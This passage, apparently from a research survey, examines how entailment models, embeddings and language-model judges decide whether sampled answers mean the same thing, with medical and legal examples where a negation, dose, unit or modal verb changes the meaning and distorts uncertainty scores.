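In both studies, the entailment model's mistake was mostly to separate answers that meant the same thing, and it did so when the wording was long. The worrying scores for merging answers with different meanings came from embeddings and internal representations, which Lamb and colleagues didn't test.

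Their audit also gives little evidence that the entailment model can judge near-identical answers that differ in one fact, since ordinary samples contain few of them. Hoche and colleagues note that a right and a wrong answer rarely end in the same words naturally, so they found only 491 such pairs. Clinical and legal answers may include more of these pairs, because a single number or a "not" can change the meaning.

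If the 94% is a share of the 100 questions sampled, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 97%. The team's check could also have missed some errors, because a reviewer who starts from Claude's verdicts may overlook Claude's mistakes and count those groupings as correct. McCabe and colleagues' annotator avoided this problem by sorting answers from scratch, which takes longer.

In the audit, an entailment model grouped the answers and Claude only checked the groups. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, cite the 94% figure from that audit as evidence that grouping by a language model is reliable, but they group answers differently. A Qwen model reads each reply along with a list of the answers found so far, and either picks one or adds a new one. The 94% doesn't measure how well that works. Matta and colleagues do leave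 out refusals, which removes the most common error in the audit.

In the main experiments, the same Qwen model both wrote the answers and judged them. To check that the judge wasn't biasing the results, the researchers repeated the tests with nine other models writing the answers and Qwen still judging. This could show whether Qwen treats its own answers differently, but not whether it makes the same mistakes on every model's answers.

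### When a model also decides which answers are right

Computing the AUROC requires labelling each answer right or wrong. Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers usually have a program or a model compare each answer with a reference. But this comparison also involves judging whether two answers mean the same. If the labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the groups, those mistakes can raise an agreement score's AUROC.

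An entailment model can separate answers that mean the same, as an example in *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) shows. Six replies to a question about the third planet from the sun contain three answers: Earth, Saturn and Mars. An entailment model sorted them into five groups, partly because "The answer is Saturn" doesn't entail "It is not Earth, it's Saturn". The extra groups raise the count-based entropy from 1.01 to 1.56. *SINdex* proposes replacing entailment models with embeddings, and its embedding method found the three correct groups.

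Abdaljalil and colleagues also used embeddings to decide which answers were right. They counted an answer as right if its cosine with the reference was above 0.95, and as a hallucination otherwise. With Hoche and colleagues' encoder, the cosine between a correct sentence and a bare reference averaged only 0.36. Abdaljalil and colleagues used a different encoder to label the answers, but if its cosines are even roughly similar, many correct full-sentence answers would have counted as hallucinations. Wordy answers are also more likely to end up in separate groups, which raises the uncertainty score. The evaluation would then have counted some long, correct answers as hallucinations that the score had detected.

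The size of this effect depends on whether the labelling errors are related to the score. Let α be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and β the share labelled right that are really wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(true AUROC − 0.5)

When α is 0.15 and β is 0.05, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, so random labelling errors make a good method look worse than it is.

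Labelling errors that are related to the score can instead raise its measured AUROC. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong, and a score flags only the wordy ones, which are nine of the right answers and six of the wrong ones. It flags 15% of each group, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the labelling model marks every wordy answer as wrong and labels the rest correctly, it makes only nine mistakes, but the measured AUROC rises to 0.65, and the score appears to detect errors when it only detects length.

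Nine mistakes in a hundred is a realistic error rate. Lamb and colleagues labelled the same trivia answers by word overlap with the reference answer and with an entailment model, and the labels agreed 91% of the time. They took this as support for using word overlap, but it also means that one of the two labels is wrong for the other 9% of answers.

Word overlap and entailment models make different mistakes, so using one to label answers as correct and the other to group them reduces the circularity. But word overlap can make crude mistakes. According to McCabe and colleagues, Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. That rule would accept a dose of 50 mg when the reference answer is 5 mg, because the two dosage sentences compared earlier score 0.8. McCabe and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini rate each answer's consistency with the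 reference from 0 to 100, following earlier work that accepted ratings above 70. They grouped the answers with an entailment model, so the two steps at least used different models.

Hoche and colleagues faced a more complicated version of the problem because their judge learned from labels that a model had made. As a precaution, they used Qwen2.5 32B to label the training answers and Llama 3.1 70B to label the test answers. Both models only compared an answer with a reference, which is easier than deciding from their own knowledge whether it is true. Two models can still make the same mistake, so the researchers go too far when they say that using two removes any dependency between the labels. If both models accept answers with a slightly wrong date, the new judge learns to ignore such errors, and the test doesn't penalise it for doing so.

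The pairs with a replaced fact are better evidence on this point because no model had to label the correct answers. Hoche and colleagues chose them by exact match with the reference. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false versions, and some of its replacements may have been poor. Still, the encoder's mean similarity for these pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after training, and a lenient labelling model can't explain that drop.

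## Which medical and legal differences do these models miss?

In medicine, two answers are the same if they lead to the same treatment. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words, but a doctor would treat the patient the same way. In law, two answers are the same if they give everyone involved the same rights and duties. By these standards, adding a long explanation may not make an answer different, but changing one character can, as when 100 µg becomes 100 mg, which is a thousand times as much.

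Someone has to write this standard down before a model can apply it. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers did so for kidney biopsy reports. They made four kinds of test pairs: identical phrases, phrases with exactly the same meaning, phrases "similar enough" for their purposes, and different phrases. "True" and "Present" count as the same when the question is whether a finding is there. Numbers must match exactly, so a judge that accepts 14 for 15 fails. The researchers also gave the judge each pair in both orders to check that its output didn't change.

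### Small changes that alter a treatment or a duty

The answers in each pair below differ by at most a few words. The last column gives the logical relation between them, which affects how an entailment model should group them.

| What changes | One answer | A near copy | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Evidence of tumour | No evidence of tumour | Contradict |
| Dose | Take 5 mg a day | Take 50 mg a day | Contradict |
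| Unit | Inject 100 micrograms | Inject 100 milligrams | Contradict |
| Side | Remove the left kidney | Remove the right kidney | Contradict |
| Timing | Take methotrexate once a week | Take methotrexate once a day | Contradict |
| Certainty | The scan shows pneumonia | The scan may show pneumonia | First implies second |
| Person | The patient had a heart attack | The patient's sister had a heart attack | Can both be true |
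| "Shall" and "may" | The landlord shall repair the roof | The landlord may repair the roof | First implies second |
| Exception | The tenant may not sublet | The tenant may not sublet without consent | First implies second |
| Condition | The buyer may cancel | The buyer may cancel if delivery is late | First implies second |
| Date | The buyer must pay within 14 days | The buyer must pay within 30 days | First implies second |
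| Standard of proof | She must prove it beyond reasonable doubt | She must prove it on the balance of probabilities | First implies second |
| Jurisdiction | Six years to sue, in England | Five years to sue, in Scotland | Can both be true |

Some of these mistakes can be deadly. Doctors prescribe methotrexate for arthritis as a weekly dose, and a patient who takes that dose every day can die.

Medical notes often combine several of these distinctions in one sentence. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, describes a patient who denies chest pain, whose sister had a heart attack at 45, and who may get a statin if their blood fats stay high. A program that searches only for the names of conditions and drugs would find chest pain, a heart attack and a statin, although the patient has none of the three. Stinard therefore labels every mention as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical,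 part of the family history, or past. *ClinicalBench* tests whether a system finds the right facts in hospital records, not whether a model can judge if answers agree, but it does show that software can lose these distinctions. In eight of its 400 questions, the reference answer wrongly attributed to the patient a disease that the record listed under family history.

### Opposite findings with nearly the same embedding

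Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, had fifteen language models pull facts out of pathology and radiology reports from three hospitals. When the extracted fact was free text, they scored it by its cosine similarity to the experts' version. To choose an encoder for this, they compared two general-purpose ones and one trained on medical text, using sixteen example pairs. These are six of them:

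| Pair | Same meaning? | General encoder (MiniLM) | General encoder (MPNet) | Medical encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | No | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | No | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | No | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | Yes | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| CHF / Congestive heart failure | Yes | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
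| Renal cell carcinoma / RCC | Yes | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

All three encoders score the opposite tumour findings as more alike than the two names for a heart attack, so any threshold that accepts the heart attack pair also accepts the tumour pair. At a threshold of 0.9, the medical encoder gets both pairs wrong. Suppose a model reads one scan ten times and reports no tumour six times and a tumour four times. The encoder puts all ten answers in one group, and the entropy is 0. If the model instead answers "heart attack" five times and "myocardial infarction" five times, the encoder puts the answers in two groups, and the entropy is 0.69. The score therefore ranks the contradictory tumour answers as more trustworthy than the heart attack answers, which all mean the same thing.

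Training on medical text helped the encoder with vocabulary, as the abbreviations show, but it also raised the scores of pairs that should be far apart. The encoder gave the bladder and the head and neck a score of 0.77, higher than it gave a kidney cancer and its abbreviation. The two negated pairs were among its three highest-scoring pairs out of sixteen.

These pairs are illustrations, so they can't show how often an encoder makes such mistakes. They are also very short. In a full sentence, "no" would be a smaller part of the text, and the similarity would probably be even higher.

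Spaanderman and colleagues still chose the medical encoder because it handled medical terms best, but they warned about negation. They recommend recording negated, uncertain and conditional statements in fixed categories rather than free text. Many of their own fields already use fixed categories. For example, when asked about ulceration in a melanoma report, the model has to answer "Yes", "No" or "Not specified", and code can compare those answers without an encoder.

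They also tried self-consistency as one of six prompting methods, taking either the majority answer or the one with the highest cosine similarity to the others as the final output. Choosing by similarity works poorly when the answers give opposite findings. If six of ten samples are "No evidence of tumour" and four are "Evidence of tumour", the medical encoder gives each majority answer an average similarity of 0.982 to the other nine, and each minority answer 0.973. The majority still wins, but by so little that ordinary differences in wording could reverse the result.

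High similarity between medical answers is therefore weak evidence that they agree. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B ten times about afibrinogenemia, a rare clotting disorder. All ten replies were worded differently, and their mean semantic similarity was 0.98. They may well have agreed, since a separate model judge gave them an average of 0.95 out of 1 against the reference answer. But a similarity of 0.98 isn't enough to establish agreement if an encoder can give opposite findings 0.96. The judge's grades weren't very stable either. When it regraded the same answers to a different set of questions, about medicines, the intraclass correlation between its grades was 0.69, where 1 would mean identical grades each time.

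### One changed negation in a radiology report

Unlike an encoder, a prompted language model can be told what matters. Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025) tested whether such an instruction is enough in *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*. They had Llama 3.1 copy radiology reports with a single negation changed, so that "back muscle spasm" became "no back muscle spasm". They then told four language models to score the similarity of each original and its altered copy out of 10, focusing on technical content rather than style. The models also scored pairs of identical reports for comparison.

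| Model | Identical reports | One negation changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| BioMistral 7B | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 |

The scores barely changed. Llama 3.1's scores changed the most, but it still scored contradictory reports higher than BioMistral scored identical ones. BioMistral's extra training on biomedical text didn't help it detect the difference.

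The altered reports may have differed by more than the researchers intended. In two of the three printed examples, Llama 3.1 changed two findings. In one, it added "no" before the muscle spasm and removed a "no" elsewhere, so the new report described nerve pressure that the original had ruled out. The models' scores are even harder to defend for pairs that differ this much.

All four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the judges available now. The high scores are also partly due to the question. Most of the text in each pair is identical, so 8.7 out of 10 is a reasonable answer to "how similar are these?" But a doctor needs to know whether the patient has a muscle spasm, and a similarity score averages that finding with the rest of the text.

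Pearson and colleagues then tried a narrower question. A separate program extracted the medical terms from both reports, and Llama 3.1 decided for each shared term whether the two reports used it in the same context or a different one. The final score is

score = N_match / (N_match + 2·N_missing + 1.5·N_mismatch + N_surplus)

where N_match counts the shared terms with the same context, and N_mismatch those with a different one, for instance because one report negates the finding. Missing terms appear only in the senior radiologist's final report, and surplus terms only in the junior's draft. On 115 real pairs of drafts and final reports, the new score matched the radiologists' own rating, after rounding, 67% of the time. Llama 3.1 alone managed 43%, and a simple count of shared words 57%.

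The formula still averages across findings. If two reports share nine findings but one finding is negated in one report, the score is 8 / (8 + 1.5), or 0.84. For an agreement check, the nine separate verdicts are more useful than the total, because the judge could keep two reports apart as soon as it finds one important difference. But if the judge wrongly reports a difference on 5% of findings, independently, this rule will separate 37% of matching pairs of nine-finding reports.

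### How much better are stronger judges?

Language models can do well at spotting clinically important differences when researchers design the judge for the task. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), a language-model judge decided whether the errors in an automatic transcript of a conversation with a patient had no, minimal or significant impact on its clinical meaning. This is close to the work of a sameness judge, because a wrong transcript can share nearly all its words with the right one. The judge matched the reference labels in 90% of cases.

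Percentages like this can flatter a judge when one category is common. If 95 of 100 pairs really match, a judge that always answers "same" is right 95% of the time and misses every difference. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each of the two judges gave its verdicts at random in the same proportions as before. The judge that always answers "same" has a κ of 0, and perfect agreement has a κ of 1. The transcript judge had a κ of 0.82.

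The judge was weakest on the middle category, errors with minimal impact. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 77% for these errors, compared with 85% for significant impact and 95% for no impact. Two clinicians had the same trouble, scoring 80% and 29% on minimal impact. According to Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, the researchers had used an automated search to find a good prompt, so a judge with a generic prompt might do worse.

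Other studies report high agreement between two models, which is weaker evidence. In *MedDialBench* (2026), Qwen3-Max judged whether a diagnosis meant the same as the correct one, and it agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on 220 cases with a κ of 0.88. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters compared answers about medical images with the reference answers. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of 500 examples and with a larger Qwen model on 95%. These figures suggest that a small judge can often replace a large one, but they don't show that either is right, because two judges that both treat "possible pneumonia" as "pneumonia" still agree on that pair.

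Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies, published up to February 2026, in which language models judged medical text. Among the studies they compared, 13 reported how often the judge agreed with experts, with a median of 83%, and ten reported κ, with a median of 0.78. These results are encouraging, but most of these judges graded a single answer for qualities such as accuracy, completeness, safety or empathy, and a judge that does this well can still miss a changed dose.

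Two results in the review come from tasks closer to judging whether two answers mean the same thing, and both are worse than the medians. The lowest agreement among the thirteen studies was 66%, when GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a medical concept was the correct match for a term or was broader, narrower or unrelated. Six of the thirteen pairs in the table of small changes differ in roughly this way, because one answer is stronger than the other but doesn't contradict it.

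In the other result, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts in a study of simulated patients. Its κ with human annotators was 0.78 on unaltered concepts and 0.24, not far above chance, on "perturbed" ones. Li and colleagues don't explain how the concepts were altered, so the low figure can't be attributed to negation, dose or any other particular change. The drop does suggest that a judge's score on ordinary text can be a poor guide to its score on altered text, even for a strong model.

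Model judges can also get timing wrong. Li and colleagues describe a study of diagnosis codes in which judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled conditions from the patient's past. Experts disagree with each other too, which makes them an uncertain standard. In another study, one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

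### Equivalent wording that a judge rejects

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat two wordings of the same medical fact as different. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared AI-written conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, expert summaries of medical evidence. They broke each Cochrane conclusion into single facts, and a judge decided whether the AI's conclusion supported each one. Two doctors did the same for 119 facts, and a third settled their disagreements.

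The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other (85% of the time on average, against 83%). Jung and colleagues examined its mistakes and found that it had rejected clinically equivalent wording that the experts had accepted. So a much newer language model still makes false splits in medicine, as entailment models do on general knowledge, though less often.

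More reasoning made the judge worse. Its F1 score, averaged over the two labels, fell from 0.87 with no reasoning to 0.70 at a higher reasoning setting. A model that reasons for longer may object to more small differences, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

A strict judge can also distort results outside agreement checks. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen models medical exam questions with and without the multiple-choice options. Without the options, Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each free-text answer matched the answer key. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Most of that drop is probably real, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it. But if Sonnet 5 rejected one correct answer in ten because of its wording, and accepted no wrong ones, the true accuracy without the options would be 56.6%.

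Some differences disappear before a judge sees the answers. Methods that check long texts usually break them into single claims first. Jung and colleagues had doctors inspect 469 facts that a model had extracted this way, and the doctors found 96.4% of them faithful to the source, which leaves about 17 that weren't. According to one source, "some studies" had found less toxicity from chemotherapy in patients who took melatonin, but the extracted fact described a more general association. Another extracted fact kept the warning that a drug might modestly raise the risk of lymphoma but left out the estimate, a hazard ratio of 2.64 with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 7.51. That range runs from slightly less risk to more than seven times the risk.

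This step can turn a cautious finding in one answer and a firm one in another into the same sentence, and even a perfect judge would then group the two answers together. Shortening answers before grouping them, which is meant to fix false splits, carries the same risk.

### Why legal answers are hard for entailment models

The tests described so far are medical, so applying their results to law means extrapolating. Embeddings probably have the same weakness with legal text. If adding "no" to a three-word phrase leaves the similarity at 0.96, replacing "shall" with "may" in a long contract clause is unlikely to lower it much.

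Entailment models face a different problem that even an error-free model would have. In five of the six legal pairs in the table, the first answer is stronger than the second and implies it. For example, a tenant who may not sublet at all may not sublet without consent, a landlord who must repair the roof is allowed to repair it, and a buyer who pays within 14 days has also paid within 30.

A perfect entailment model would correctly separate these pairs under the strict rule, which requires entailment in both directions. It would merge all five under the relaxed rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies. Suppose six of ten answers say that a tenant may not sublet, and four say that she may not sublet without consent. All ten answers would count as agreeing under the relaxed rule. If the lease allows subletting with consent, a tenant who trusts the majority answer will not ask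 for consent.

But the strict rule also treats "The tenant may not sublet" and "The tenant may not sublet, and most leases in the building have the same clause" as different, although both give the tenant the same rights. Neither rule distinguishes a detail that limits a right from one that doesn't.

A question about consequences could. Two legal answers give the same rights and duties if they lead to the same result in every possible case, so one case with different results is enough to separate them:

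- A landlord who leaves the roof alone breaks the contract under "shall" but not under "may".
- A tenant who sublets with consent breaks only the rule that has no exception.
- A buyer who cancels after an on-time delivery needs the unconditional right.
- A payment on day 20 meets one deadline and misses the other.
- Evidence that makes a fraud 70% likely is enough on the balance of probabilities but not beyond reasonable doubt.

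No such case exists for the remark about other leases in the building. A prompted language model could look for a separating case before judging whether two answers agree. The prompt would need its own test, because the model might miss a separating case or invent one.

Differences in jurisdiction are harder to judge because both answers may be correct. The time limit for suing over a breach of contract is usually six years in England and five in Scotland. If half the replies give six years and half give five, and none names a country, they appear to contradict each other. But the model may be able to state both rules correctly, and the replies may differ only because the question doesn't specify a country. If all the replies give six years, they agree but are wrong for a user in Edinburgh. The judge can't detect this error because the user's location is in neither the question nor the answers.

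### Which errors belong to which kind of judge

Missing a plain "no" in a short phrase is mainly a weakness of embeddings. A better threshold can't fix it because the opposite findings score higher than the synonyms, but different training might. Hoche and colleagues' encoder became much better at separating general facts after it was trained on wrong answers to the same question, so negated findings and altered doses might serve as training examples in medicine. Training on ordinary medical text didn't have this effect on the encoder Spaanderman and colleagues chose.

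The small language models in the radiology study had the same weakness, but they had to score similarity. A strong current model choosing between "same" and "different" would very probably tell "Evidence of tumour" apart from "No evidence of tumour". It is more likely to miss the difference when the "no" is one word in a two-page report.

The errors that persist in stronger models mostly involve differences of degree, such as a broader term, a weaker claim or a change with minimal impact. Experts often disagree about these too. When Jung and colleagues also asked their two doctors whether a Cochrane review supported, contradicted or did not support each of 129 facts from AI-written conclusions, the doctors gave different labels to 31% of the facts. A more capable model can't settle such cases by reading more carefully, because the right verdict depends on what the reader will do with the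 answer. The difference between "shows pneumonia" and "may show pneumonia" matters to a doctor deciding whether to order another scan, but not to a clerk sorting reports by organ.

Doses, units, dates and sides of the body leave much less room for disagreement. Code can extract them from two answers, convert the units and compare the results, and it will never match 50 mg with 5 mg. But the comparison doesn't show whether 50 mg is the recommended dose or one the answer warns against.

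## How can answers that read alike disagree?

Suppose a nurse asks a model how to start a treatment, and all ten replies say "start with a low dose". A perfect sameness judge correctly puts them in one group, because they all give the same advice, and the entropy is 0. But if she had asked for a number, half the replies might have said 5 mg and half 10 mg. The score doesn't measure agreement on the specific dose, which she needs to know.

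### How exact does an answer have to be?

Whether a vague answer matches a specific one depends on what the reader will use it for. In the example from Farquhar and colleagues about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, the judge treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers. The reference answer gave only the year, and the researchers thought the exact day probably didn't matter here, though it would in other contexts. The two answers are the same for someone drawing a timeline by year, but a lawyer who needs to know whether a contract signed on 15 September 1998 came before the launch can't tell from "1998".

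Imagine ten replies to that question: four say "1998", three say "1 October 1998" and three say "1 November 1998".

| How the replies count | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the year matters | 10 | 0 |
| Only the day matters, so the four vague replies drop out | 3 and 3 | 0.69 |
| Strict entailment in both directions | 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 |

An entailment model under the strict rule gives the last figure whatever the reader needs.

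A model that doesn't know the answer can also give evasive replies that agree with each other. GPT-4 tended to give long, heavily hedged answers in the biography test, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to use as few words as possible. They also set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Without that rule, repeated refusals could have counted as perfect agreement.

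A hedge on its own is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64% of hedged answers were wrong, against 40% of unhedged ones, but three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. When the models answered questions that lacked necessary context, only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) first stated an assumption or noted the missing context.

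*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes how different readings of a question can lead to the same answer. The matching answers can then hide the disagreement completely. Ten replies of "yes" to "Did Roosevelt win the election?" would look unanimous even if five referred to Theodore in 1904 and five to Franklin in 1932.

### Long answers that differ in one claim

Two long replies about a patient may share nineteen claims and differ on the twentieth, which gives the dose. If all the other sampled answers support the nineteen shared claims but only half support the dose, the average support across the twenty claims is 0.975. The lowest support for any claim is 0.5, which shows the disagreement much more clearly.

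Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* that using the lowest score instead of the average reduced the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But they measured accuracy as the share of true claims in the reply, which is itself an average, so the test favours averaging. A patient cares more about the dose than about the other nineteen claims, and they accept that the lowest score may be the better choice where the risk is high.

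Either summary first needs a score for each claim. To get these scores, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and asked new questions about each one, because resampled sentences often changed the subject, with one version covering a person's family and the next their profession. In their test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. These yielded 150 claims, 45 of them false. The method beat the alternatives they tried, but it can miss a disagreement at any step.

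**Splitting the text.** Farquhar and colleagues agreed with how the model split every biography. Other texts are harder to split. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that splitting too finely can strip away context, as happened to the melatonin finding in Jung and colleagues' study. When a statement with several parts was not split, the checking model tended to accept it on evidence for only some of them, according to an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

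*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tests whether lost context matters by asking if restoring it would change the verdict on the claim. The same test would work for agreement. If restoring the missing words would make the judge stop treating two claims as agreeing, then splitting the answers into claims removed something important.

Writing the questions was the main source of errors, according to Farquhar and colleagues. The model sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim, so they prompted it twice, for three questions each time. Bouchard and colleagues explain why some claims are hard to turn into good questions. One example is "Katherine Ryan was an actor." She is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and varied replies don't indicate an error. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?"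 instead reveals the answer.

Bouchard and colleagues tested the question method on biographies and on science and geography texts from five models. Its best version averaged an AUROC of 0.60 across the ten combinations of model and text type, while simply checking whether the other full replies supported each claim averaged 0.73. This isn't quite a test of the original method, because they used smaller claims than Farquhar and colleagues and asked one question per claim instead of six.

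When Farquhar and colleagues asked for new answers, the prompt included the biography up to that point, so an early mistake could affect all of them. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) show how misleading this can be in *IUQ*, where a model got a historical figure's profession wrong and then made up a life to fit it. Its sampled biographies were very similar, but its answers were inconsistent when the researchers asked about the profession alone in a separate session.

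Fan and colleagues have a model write a text, then ask it about each claim without showing it the surrounding text. They measure how rarely the new answers contradict that claim or earlier ones, with a score of 1 meaning no contradictions. Five models scored between 0.68 and 0.93 on biographies, many of them about lesser-known people, and between 0.91 and 0.97 on more popular topics. The same model also estimates the contradictions, so it could still overlook its own inconsistencies.

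Farquhar and colleagues' relaxed rule can group a vague answer with a specific one, and averaging over the six questions can dilute any disagreement that remains. Suppose only one question concerns the doubtful detail, and its three new answers and the original claim all differ. The entropy for that question is log 4, or 1.39, but if the other five score 0, the claim's average is only 0.23.

### The same verdict for different reasons

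Methods that start from one main reply check only what that reply contains. If the other nine samples include a warning against combining a drug with alcohol and the main reply doesn't, these methods never examine the warning. To detect what is missing, a judge needs information about what a complete answer would include.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges could tell if chatbot answers to patients' questions were complete. They used 540 answers for which clinicians had listed harmful omissions, and 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Three models each judged every answer under five versions of the instructions. The researchers then compared the models' reasons with the clinicians'.

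The verdicts matched in 14,936 of 27,135 comparisons, or 55%. A judge that called every answer incomplete would have matched 64%. Even when the verdicts matched, the reasons often didn't:

| Shared verdict | Comparisons | Same reason | Partly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 8,725 | 24.6% | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Complete | 6,211 | 49.4% | 1.3% | 49.3% |

The verdict and the reason both matched in only about 19% of all comparisons. In one case, a clinician and a model both judged advice about exercise in pregnancy to be incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's response cited missing advice on when to stop and seek care, and on conditions such as preeclampsia that make lifting weights unsafe. A revision based only on the model's criticism would have left out the clinician's warning.

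These figures need some caution. For HealthBench, the "clinician" verdict came from GPT-4.1, which checked each answer against the clinicians' criteria. In one setting the judges used those same criteria, which inflates agreement. DeLucia and colleagues say they excluded this setting from the analysis of reasons, but their counts exceed 23,472, the most comparisons the other settings allow. The accuracy figures they report imply that about 50% of verdicts matched in those other settings. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether two reasons were the same, so the table itself depends on a model's judgment of sameness.

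The same problem affects votes on multiple-choice questions, where every reply may choose B for a different reason. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, check for this in medical questions on which all eight samples chose the same option. They take the concluding claim from each explanation and have an entailment model compare every pair. The score is

mean over all pairs of min(e_ij, e_ji)

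where e_ij is the probability that claim i entails claim j. If all eight claims fully support each other, the score is 1. If they form two camps of four, with full support within each camp and none between them, 12 of the 28 pairs score 1 and the average is 0.43. The vote is unanimous in both cases.

Different reasons for the same answer aren't always a bad sign, however. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) gives an example in which models reached the same answer by two independent calculations, and treats their agreement as evidence for it. Self-consistency relies on the same idea. Different reasons are a problem when they can't all be true. Two replies that recommend the same antibiotic can support each other if one cites the likely bacteria and the other the patient's allergies. But if one assumes the infection is bacterial and the other says it is viral, at least one of them is wrong about the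 infection.

Asking the judge to explain its verdict doesn't solve the problem. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with people on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed, and asking for reasons didn't consistently bring the verdicts closer to people's. These judges were choosing the better response, but a model judging whether two answers agree could just as fluently justify treating different answers as the same.

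### What shortening removes

Wang, Wang and Yang compare only the concluding claims because the full explanations were too long for the entailment model and shared so much vocabulary that similar topics hid logical disagreement. Shortening helped expose the differences there, but it can also remove them, as when "Yes, if your kidneys are healthy" and "Yes, even with kidney disease" are both shortened to "Yes".

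Farquhar and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer with "only a name, place, or thing", which excludes any conditions. That is fine for a birthplace but risky for medical advice. A safer short form would keep any condition, exception or time limit next to the answer, but more answers that mean the same thing would then be judged different.

### Rewording the question

All the checks so far repeat the same question or ask about parts of the answer. We can also reword the question and see whether the answer changes. This can reveal errors that ordinary sampling misses, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time to one wording but a different answer to another.

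In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen small models, some general and some medical, on 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question ten times, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. The answer options stayed the same. The researchers took each model's most probable option, so the answers did not depend on random sampling.

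Between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and question set. For 15% to 37% of questions, one version got a right answer and another a wrong one. Reframing the question and switching to everyday language caused the most trouble, while abbreviations and changes between active and passive voice generally caused less. Medical training didn't reliably help. The models' stated probabilities often barely moved when the answer changed, so they were little use as a warning.

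The changes were concentrated in certain questions. On one question set, 7% of rewordings changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer. Each question had about nine rewordings, so if the changes had been independent, they would have affected nearly half the questions, but only 20% switched between right and wrong. Rewording can therefore help identify the questions that a model answers inconsistently.

These models had at most 8 billion parameters, wrote no reasoning before answering, and ran in a compressed form. Without compression, Llama's 20% fell to 12%. Larger reasoning models may well be steadier. But a deliberate search can find natural rewordings with the same meaning that lead even large commercial models to state falsehoods. A model that passes ten ordinary rewordings could still fail on another.

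### Who checks the rewording?

A changed answer is evidence of instability only if the reworded question means the same as the original. If a rewording turns "the patient has chest pain" into "the patient denies chest pain", the answer should change. So this check also needs a judge to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing.

Alkaeed and colleagues used several checks on their 2,000 rewordings. They first kept the 1,776 for which at least two of three entailment models found entailment in both directions. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed these. The language models rejected 23, but the clinician restored eight, which left 1,761. The clinician thus rejected under 1% of the rewordings that had passed the entailment models, far too few to explain changes in 7% to 17% of answers, though a second clinician might have rejected more.

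The 224 rewordings that the entailment models rejected are a bigger unknown, because the clinician didn't review them. Entailment models often reject matches when the wording differs a lot, so they may have removed good rewordings that were especially hard for the tested models. If so, the tested models are less stable than the results suggest.

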